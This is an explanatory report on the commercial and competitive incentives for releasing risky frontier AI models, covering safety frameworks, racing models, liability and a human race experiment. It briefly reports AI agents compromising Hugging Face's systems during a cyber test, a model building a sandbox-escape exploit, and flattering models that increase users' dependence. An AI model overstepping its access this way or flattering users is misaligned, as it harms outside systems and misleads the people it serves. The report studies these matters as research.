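# Corporate incentives for releasing risky AI models and the regulatory pressures they face after release

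## How a company gains from a release and who can press it afterwards

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. A few frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train these models and earn money by letting other people use them. They also test the models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. A company can therefore have a model that customers want and that its own testers consider capable of severe harm.

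In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened an HTML file. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and it now judged them sufficient. On 3 September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of the model as GPT-6 Astra.

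To tell whether OpenAI's safety policy changed what the company did in any given release, one has to know what the company stood to gain, what it had promised, and who could penalize it for a bad decision.

### What a release brings in

The most obvious gain from releasing a model is sales revenue, from individuals who pay subscriptions and businesses that pay by volume. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, lists the price of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview as $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends in and $125 per million that the model produces. By the time of release, the company has already paid most of the model's cost. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and reports that such costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year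 since 2020.

The product also ages quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best models that anyone can download. A company that holds a model back for six months may lose much of the period in which customers would pay extra for it. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Some customers will build their software around the competitor's model and may not come back.

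Other gains are less direct. Companies use people's ratings and records of their requests to tune later models. A growing user base is the clearest evidence a company can show the investors who must fund its next, more expensive training run. Researchers choosing an employer can see from a release who is building the strongest systems. These last two gains are hard to separate from sales and harder to measure, but they also encourage companies to release models.

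Much of the possible harm falls on people outside the transaction. Economists call this an externality, a cost of the company's action that doesn't appear in its own accounts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that lets someone make sexual images of a person without consent, where the harm falls on the victim. The victim might not be able to recover damages from the developer, because harms are difficult to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application and the user.

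A company may not gain from releasing a model with no safeguards, because it would lose customers and probably face lawsuits after a disaster that everyone could trace to the model. Bengio and colleagues count reputational, legal and commercial constraints among the reasons frontier companies deploy their models safely. Companies have the least incentive to do so when harm is slow, thinly spread or hard to trace.

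### Why the abilities that sell can be the dangerous ones

It is hard for a company to remove a model's dangerous software abilities and still sell the rest. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the security skill of Mythos Preview as "a direct result" of its broader coding ability. A model that can understand and modify complex software can also find security flaws in it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, which business customers pay for. The model still found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD.

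Evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on Mythos Preview and found a step up from earlier models. When given network access and explicit instructions, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment under Meta's safety framework, starts from the same premise that a strong coding model may also automate cyber tasks for attack or defence. OpenAI advertised both skills together in its launch pitch for GPT-6 Astra, which listed software engineering and cybersecurity side by side among the areas where the model was state of the art, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

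After training, a company can try to block a model's harmful uses while keeping its legitimate ones. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. In tests that involved attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other protections, such as automatic classifiers, back up the refusals. But OpenAI warned that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including some that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. Tighter safeguards therefore make the product less useful to paying customers, at least until the company learns to target them better.

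People disagree about how large the danger was. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair point against the most alarming reading, but it is weak evidence about the next model, and an uneventful launch may partly reflect safeguards. A warning that a model is dangerously good at breaking software can also work as an advertisement, because it implies that the model is very good at software.

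In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal representations, to make it either warmer and more eager for a relationship or colder and more formal. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment grew over the month, with users of the warm versions reporting about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. They showed no measurable gain in emotional or social health. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person showed a pattern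 of wanting the AI more while liking it less.

Flattery follows a similar pattern. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who had one exchange with a flattering model about a personal conflict were surer that they were right and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make repairs than the comparison groups. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

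Neither team measured subscriptions or spending, so it is an inference that liking a model leads to revenue. Kirk and colleagues' results even weaken that inference slightly, since people did not find the warm versions more helpful and tired of them somewhat. A company that judges its models by first impressions has a clear motive to make them warm, while the motive for one that tracks a month of use is weaker but more troubling, because what lasts is the attachment. The researchers could at least raise and lower warmth with little damage to the model's coherence, but nobody has an equally clean way to remove the ability to find security holes from a model that writes excellent code.

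### Forms of release, and what a company can undo

How much a company risks by releasing a model depends on whether it can reverse the release. The four forms of release below are listed from most to least reversible.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the company can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Only the company's own staff and automated systems | Restrict the model, retrain it or switch it off | Damage the model has already done, inside or outside the company |
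| Limited release | Chosen customers or partners, often as a step before general release | Monitor use, change filters, cut off a partner | Whatever partners have already learned or made with it |
| General release | Any paying or registered user | Monitor use, change filters, block accounts, withdraw the model | Outputs that users have kept, and harm already done with them |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights, the model's learned numerical settings | Publish a corrected version, ask hosting sites to delete copies | The copies that people already hold |

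The idea of a scale is older than the current models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces it to Solaiman, who described release as a gradient that trades control against openness, and to Shevlane, who coined "structured access" for offering a model through an interface the developer controls. This lets the developer enforce its usage rules and revoke access later.

One model can be at two points on the scale at once. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model heavily for coding and data generation, while certain customers had access through a limited release and the general public had none. Anthropic gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

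However, a model can do harm even when a company only uses it internally. OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks afterwards.

In principle, a company can reverse a general release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can update its filters, revoke access or shut the system down. In practice, withdrawing a model disrupts every business that has built on it, and the company loses the sales. Withdrawal becomes more expensive the longer the model has been on the market.

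Open-weight release is the only kind a company cannot undo. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual misuse, but they cannot delete copies on private machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the main remaining means of control pass to those sites and to the firms that deploy the model. Open-weight release also lets outside researchers examine the model and poorer institutions adapt it, but the company has to weigh these benefits against the risks before publication.

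### Kinds of promise

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes openly to a government or the public and can break without legal penalty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies for their most capable models.

A safety framework is a company's published account of which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve frameworks. They began as voluntary commitments, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

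A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are inadequate. It is usually part of a safety framework. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

A pause commitment depends mostly on what "inadequate" means, and the company normally decides that. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk. OpenAI could therefore release a model at its Critical level without breaching its framework, provided that OpenAI itself judged that safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

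### Who can press a company after a release

Eight groups have some hold over a company once its model is out.

- AI law: officials who enforce it can demand information, impose fines or restrict a model's sale.
- Sector regulators, which supervise one field such as banking or medicines, can limit how the firms under them use a model.
- Courts can award damages to people whom a model has harmed, or order a company to change what it does.
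- Government buyers can attach conditions to a contract or take it elsewhere.
- Customers can stop paying, and large ones can insist on safeguards first.
- Rivals can win business by releasing sooner, or by being visibly more careful.
- Investors can refuse money for the next training run, or make it depend on faster growth.
- Staff can refuse work, resign, or tell outsiders what the company's tests found.

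Several of these pressures can push a company toward either more or less caution. Among customers, for example, a hospital may want more testing while a software firm wants fewer refusals. The effect of these pressures also depends on the form of release. An order to withdraw a model has considerable effect on a general release but very little on an open-weight one.

Outsiders usually lack information too. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers often keep the results of internal tests to themselves, and that major legislation takes years while models improve from month to month. Staff may therefore know about a problem before a regulator knows what to ask, which makes them more important than their formal power suggests.

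### When a commitment has held

A commitment counts as having held here only if it led a company to decide differently than it would have on commercial interest alone. Suppose a company promises to release no model without strong safeguards, and its largest customers would have refused to buy one without them. If the company adds the safeguards and releases the model, it has kept its promise, but pressure from those customers would have produced the same result.

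Astra is a doubtful case by this standard. The delay and the limits on its most advanced cyber functions presumably had some downside for OpenAI. But they came soon after the Hugging Face incident, when a second accident would have been very bad for business, so a purely commercial company might also have waited a few weeks.

Mythos Preview is a stronger candidate. Anthropic did not plan to release it generally, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building attacks as one of the primary reasons. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage. But the limited release attracted a great deal of attention and gave access to some of the world's largest technology buyers, who would pay for the model once the credits ran out.

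No record shows what the company would have done without its promise, so evidence that the promise changed its decision has to be indirect. That evidence is most persuasive when the company made the promise before it knew what it would have to give up to keep it, when its internal plans included an earlier or wider release, and when a rival with a similar model and no such promise released its model and took the customers.

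## Economic models of the decision to release

Suppose a company has finished a model and is deciding whether to test it for one more month. The figures here are invented. Waiting would cost the company $0.2 billion in sales. It would also lower the company's chance of becoming the market leader by 3 percentage points, an expected loss of $1.5 billion if leadership is worth $50 billion. But the extra month would reveal enough faults to cut the expected damage from the model by $4 billion. The company would bear $0.5 billion of that damage through lost customers, lawsuits and repairs, and the rest would fall on strangers.

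Waiting would cost the company $1.7 billion and save it $0.5 billion, so it releases the model. Society as a whole would do better to wait. It would save the full $4 billion, and it would not lose the 3 points of market leadership, because a rival would gain them. The only remaining costs would be the $0.2 billion and the value to customers, beyond the price they pay, of using the model a month earlier. That value would have to exceed $3.8 billion to justify the release.

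| Situation | Cost of waiting | Damage avoided that counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company decides alone | $1.7bn | $0.5bn | Release |
| Society as a whole decides | $0.2bn, plus customers' lost benefit | $4bn | Wait |
| The company must pay for all damage | $1.7bn | $4bn | Wait |
| A rule makes every rival wait too | $0.2bn | $0.5bn | Wait |

If the company were liable for the full damage, it would wait, because the $4 billion in damage exceeds the $1.7 billion it would lose by waiting. It would also wait if it had to pay for any share of the damage above 42.5%. A rule requiring all rivals to test for the extra month would remove $1.5 billion of the loss from waiting, because no company would lose ground to the others. The company would then wait even though it still bore only an eighth of the damage. Until such a rule exists, the company could sincerely ask for one and still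 release the model without the extra month of testing.

A company has two reasons to release a risky AI model early: it doesn't pay for most of the harm the model may cause, and it would fall behind its rivals if it waited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies the first, an externality, as a market failure. Most of the formal economic models focus on the second, competition between companies.

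### Racing for a prize

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much teams mind losing to each other. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory no better than a disaster.

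When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level s depends on its advantage d and the enmity e between the teams. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − d, which makes its expected payoff just under s − d as well. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as s is no greater than d/e, so the leader chooses d/e, the highest safety level that keeps it ahead. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.4 and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. If the teams are equally capable, safety falls to zero.

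In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information also increases it, because teams that know they are nearly level cut safety to almost nothing, while teams that are unsure have less reason to go so far. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, points out that every team's payoff after a disaster is zero. The teams cut safety even though a disaster would ruin them too.

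*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice with a race of many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the cost and moves faster, but it risks a setback that wipes out its gains, and it earns nothing in any round in which it is caught. A third type starts out safe and then copies whatever its opponent did last. The researchers model a population of 100 developers that tend to imitate whoever is doing better, rather than working out the best strategy, and calculate which type would take over.

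When the prize is large and close, developers as a group do better by all being safe if the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is now the speed of unsafe development. But imitation leads them to safe play only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 comes from how developers share the prize. A safe developer gets half of it against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer that avoids a setback gets all of it against a safe opponent and half against another unsafe one. Added across both kinds of opponent, the unsafe developer's share is three halves and the safe developer's is one half.

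At an unsafe speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe play still wins. The problem persists even at a speed of 1.1, where the same formulas give a range of 9% to 70%.

Below the lower threshold, the whole group benefits more from unsafe development than from safe development, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there could do harm. That conclusion depends on whose losses the model counts. In the main version, a setback hurts only the developer who took the risk, and the pattern stays the same when all the racers share the loss. Adding harm to people outside the race would make safety worthwhile at lower risks, and so widen the range in which regulation helps. In a very long race, earnings in each round matter more than the prize, and the safe and copying types tend to take over.

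Han's later review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), compared two kinds of penalty. Punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces harmful risk-taking but also suppresses useful risk-taking. Punishing only developers who broke a voluntary safety commitment reduces the harmful kind without suppressing the useful kind. The promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit carry no such penalty. All these results describe simulated developers, though experimenters have since had people play a development race.

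### When ordinary incentives reward safety

Neither of these models includes customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, starts from the ordinary reasons companies make safe products: market forces, liability law and regulation. In the worked example, each would raise the damage the company bears above $0.5 billion.

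Market forces keep products safe only under fairly demanding conditions. The company and its customers must both know how safe the product is, customers must care about safety, and the company must expect to deal with them for a long time. An unsafe product then sells for less and damages the company's reputation. Customers of an AI company can rarely judge how safe its product is, just as airline passengers can't judge the software that flies the plane. The company may also overestimate the product's safety, and will then spend too little on it even if it means well.

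Better information for buyers would still not protect people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian in front of a car with faulty brakes. Liability law can correct this if the pedestrian can sue. Askell and colleagues contrast this with facial recognition, where safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they bring in if nobody can hold it liable. Microsoft called for regulation of the technology for this reason.

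How much a company loses by waiting depends on the advantage of being first, which Askell and colleagues do not assume is large. The first company in a market can tie customers to its product and hire scarce researchers. Later ones can copy its research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clearer. Some studies find that late entrants often do better. If so, the race to the bottom would be weaker. The race may also have no end. Companies would still hurry to stay ahead, but one that fell behind might catch up later, so the 3 points in the worked example may overstate the loss from a delay.

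Askell and colleagues described the problem as one of cooperation. Companies are more likely to hold back together if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone is careful and lose a lot when nobody is. It also helps if a careful company loses little when a rival cheats, and if the rival gains little by cheating. Askell and colleagues assumed, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this, and warned that describing companies this way can help make it true.

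### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the externality and the contest separately. In the model, three companies each divide their computing power between serving customers, research that makes AI models more capable, and safety research. A company moving at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research. The race runs through a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

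The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Gan adds the danger of having a capable model in use to the danger of training a stronger one, and reduces both as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower company therefore reaches each stage better prepared but spends longer exposed to danger there. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

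The companies also compete for a commercial prize. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

Each company can work out how much a month's delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Gan measures this reduction as a fall in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards. (If they add up to H, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^−H.) Under a common rule that sets one pace for all companies, a month's delay needs to cut cumulative hazard by only 0.25% to make up for receiving the money later. The prize doesn't affect this figure, because one of the companies wins it at any pace. A company in a race bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the cut must be three times as large, or 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds a further 7.5% to the required cut.

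The racing company's requirement is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (the cost of being paid a month later), κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

The takeoff period lasts 18 months when the three companies race, and would last 69 months under a common rule. The table shows the effect on risk, including two hypothetical cases in which Gan keeps only one of the two motives.

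| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only: each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only: speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

How much the contest explains depends on which motive Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap to the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A company that bears a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest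 explains 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, or 44% on average.

In this model, one company does little to reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, because they are still competing with each other for the prize. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule would bring.

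More safety work does not slow the race either. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing companies would raise their capability research to 75%, and the risk would still be about 54%. If they devoted the same share to safety but moved at a common pace, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

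Gan's inputs are scenario figures, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then set the strength of the contest to the value that would make racing companies choose that share. The contest's large share is therefore partly a result of the method, which attributes to the contest everything that discounting and the externality don't explain.

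The method also fails at lower levels of danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the externality alone push companies past the 50% share, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, although those answers did not assume a takeoff at full speed. If such figures are more plausible, the externality deserves more weight than the headline result gives it. Companies in the model earn nothing from customers during development, so the model applies more directly to the pace of development than to the release of a finished product.

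### Whether rivals can hold back together

In Gan's model, the race speeds up as more companies compete. Two companies would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50%, and four would spend 95%, the most the model allows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety.

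They also find that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. As Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, a firm may support common rules simply because they relieve it of the pressure to keep up.

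Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm can do. If a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, they expect its rivals to slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one company restrains itself drastically, but their response to a small restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what else each company has at stake, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan assumes the prize is exactly three times that stake, so a small restraint has no effect on rivals. Neither side has data from real companies to settle this.

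In practice, companies watch each other and adjust their pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop their technology at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The paper examines whether firms that care only about profit would keep to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to.

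Whether the firms race or keep to a slower pace depends on the hazard. In the formulas below, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's capability grows. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain the slower pace, and constant racing by both no longer makes sense for either. Between the two limits, either outcome can occur. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

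In that middle range both firms would prefer the slower pace, but a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead. In one numerical example, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. The difference is small, but a firm that cares only about profit will keep racing.

So a great enough danger can restrain companies without outside pressure, but only because they fear for their own profits. In this model, a disaster that harmed the public but left the firms in business would not slow them down.

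Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that build models internally and reveal them only on deployment. At moderate levels of danger, these firms keep to the slower pace only if the delay before deployment is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm could race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival noticed. Keeping a powerful model in-house may protect the public from misuse, but it makes it harder for rivals to trust each other's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal work.

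Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), looks more closely at trust. It begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In the paper's model, a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will push the technology. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other is the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can backfire because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

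Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it mostly helps. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model move only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what a rival has just done, so each can hold back on the condition that the other does the same.

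### Competition that raises safety spending

Many people use frontier models through other businesses, such as a travel agency with a customer-service chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain. One provider trains a model and decides how much to spend on making it safer. It then bargains over a fee with each of several competing firms, which add their own safety training and compete for customers. If the travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays a penalty. More training data makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

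Competition among the firms that build on the AI model generally raises their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The companies Gan models race for much the same reason, to take a prize from each other. In the market Tsoy models, this motive favours safety because the firm that sells the product pays for its accidents.

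An AI provider's safety work benefits every firm that uses its model, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees, so it may invest too little in safety. In Tsoy's economic model, a legal minimum level of safety increases this investment, whether the minimum applies to the provider or to the firms. A very strict minimum cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

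Tsoy's results apply to everyday errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, not to catastrophes. They are good evidence against the idea that competition always makes AI products less safe. They are much less informative about a cyberattack on people who have no dealings with the provider or the firm, since neither may ever have to pay for the damage.

### Liability and approval before release

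Liability law is meant to make companies pay for harm to strangers too. In the worked example, it gives the company enough reason to wait, provided that the company can pay for the damage. Suppose the $4 billion benefit of an extra month of testing comes from cutting the chance of a $400 billion disaster by one percentage point, and the company's total assets are worth $100 billion. The company can't lose more than it has, so the extra month saves it only 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, while waiting costs it $1.7 billion. It therefore releases the model even though it is legally liable for all the damage. It would wait only if it had more than $170 billion to lose.

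In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a defendant can't pay for all the harm it causes. A court can't collect more than the defendant owns, so the damages a company can expect to pay stop rising once the harm exceeds its assets. A company with less than $200 billion in assets therefore has no financial reason to reduce a possible $400 billion disaster to a $200 billion one. A high stock-market value offers less protection than it seems to, because much of it would vanish after the disaster. Compulsory insurance would increase the sum available to victims, up to the point where the insurers ran out of money.

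Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race as a game between the United States and China and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again, though it may not be possible to collect that much.

In an earlier article (1984), Shavell compared liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Companies usually know their own products best, and courts act only after something has gone wrong, so the first and last points tend to favour liability. The other two favour regulation when harms are very large or hard to trace, as the worst harms from frontier models could be. Askell and colleagues note that economists still disagree about whether using both together is efficient.

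The strongest kind of regulation on these grounds is approval before release, which requires a company to show a public authority that a product is safe enough before selling it, as makers of medicines must. Approval does not depend on what the company owns or on whether victims can prove who harmed them. If it applies to every rival, it also removes the $1.5 billion cost of falling behind. A compulsory month of testing would then cost the company in the example $0.2 billion and save it $0.5 billion, so the company would have little reason to resist the rule.

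But the authority has to know roughly how much a month of testing is worth, and the company has most of the evidence. If the month prevented only $0.1 billion of damage, the rule would cost more than it saved and keep a useful product from customers. Han's warning about suppressing useful risk-taking and Tsoy's about providers leaving the market both apply here. A national rule would also leave foreign rivals free to move ahead, so part of the competition to release first would return.

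Regulators also have to decide at what point an approval rule applies. If companies need permission only for general release, they can keep racing with models they use internally. Their rivals can't see those models, and Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that restraint is hardest to sustain in that situation.

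## Experiments in which people and AI models play a development race

Economic models of a race have to assume how competitors behave. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a race instead. The experiment is a two-player version of the earlier model with 100 simulated developers, which Han co-wrote.

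### The rules of the game

Each participant represents a company racing against one other. In every round, both choose at the same time whether to develop their technology safely, which moves them forward 1 step, or unsafely, which moves them 1.5 steps. They then see what the other chose. Each round also earns them points:

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
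|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earns a player 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The player who has gone further by the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

Only the winner then risks a setback, which wipes out everything they earned in the race. The risk is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

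Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. In the 60% and 90% groups, both players therefore do much better if both always choose Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe finishes half a step ahead and can win the prize. In the 60% group, this raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 103, because the chance of a setback is still under 7%. In the 90% group, it raises them to 99.

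### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each person's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe, especially in the 90% group.

Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. The main regressions cover 338 people and 2,888 decisions, starting from the second round. Participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict their decisions.

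The first result fits evolutionary theory poorly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a model of this game in which competitors respond strongly to payoffs. In that model, unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% between the same two risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit their model to the human data only by assuming much noisier choices. The profit from a single unsafe move may also help explain why the higher maximum had so little effect.

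After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple tests). They ran the three groups on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. Choices do not clearly differ between the risk levels in a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

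### Copying a rival and falling behind

After rejecting both predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how people's choices depended on what had already happened in the race. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. Among players whose own last move was safe, a rival's unsafe move had a coefficient of 0.61 to 0.64 in the fullest regressions, which multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9. A player in this group who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

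The preregistered type of regression gives a smaller effect, with a coefficient of 0.28 (odds about 1.3 times higher) that narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). This regression lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play, so it may attribute some of the similarity between two players to the pair rather than to copying.

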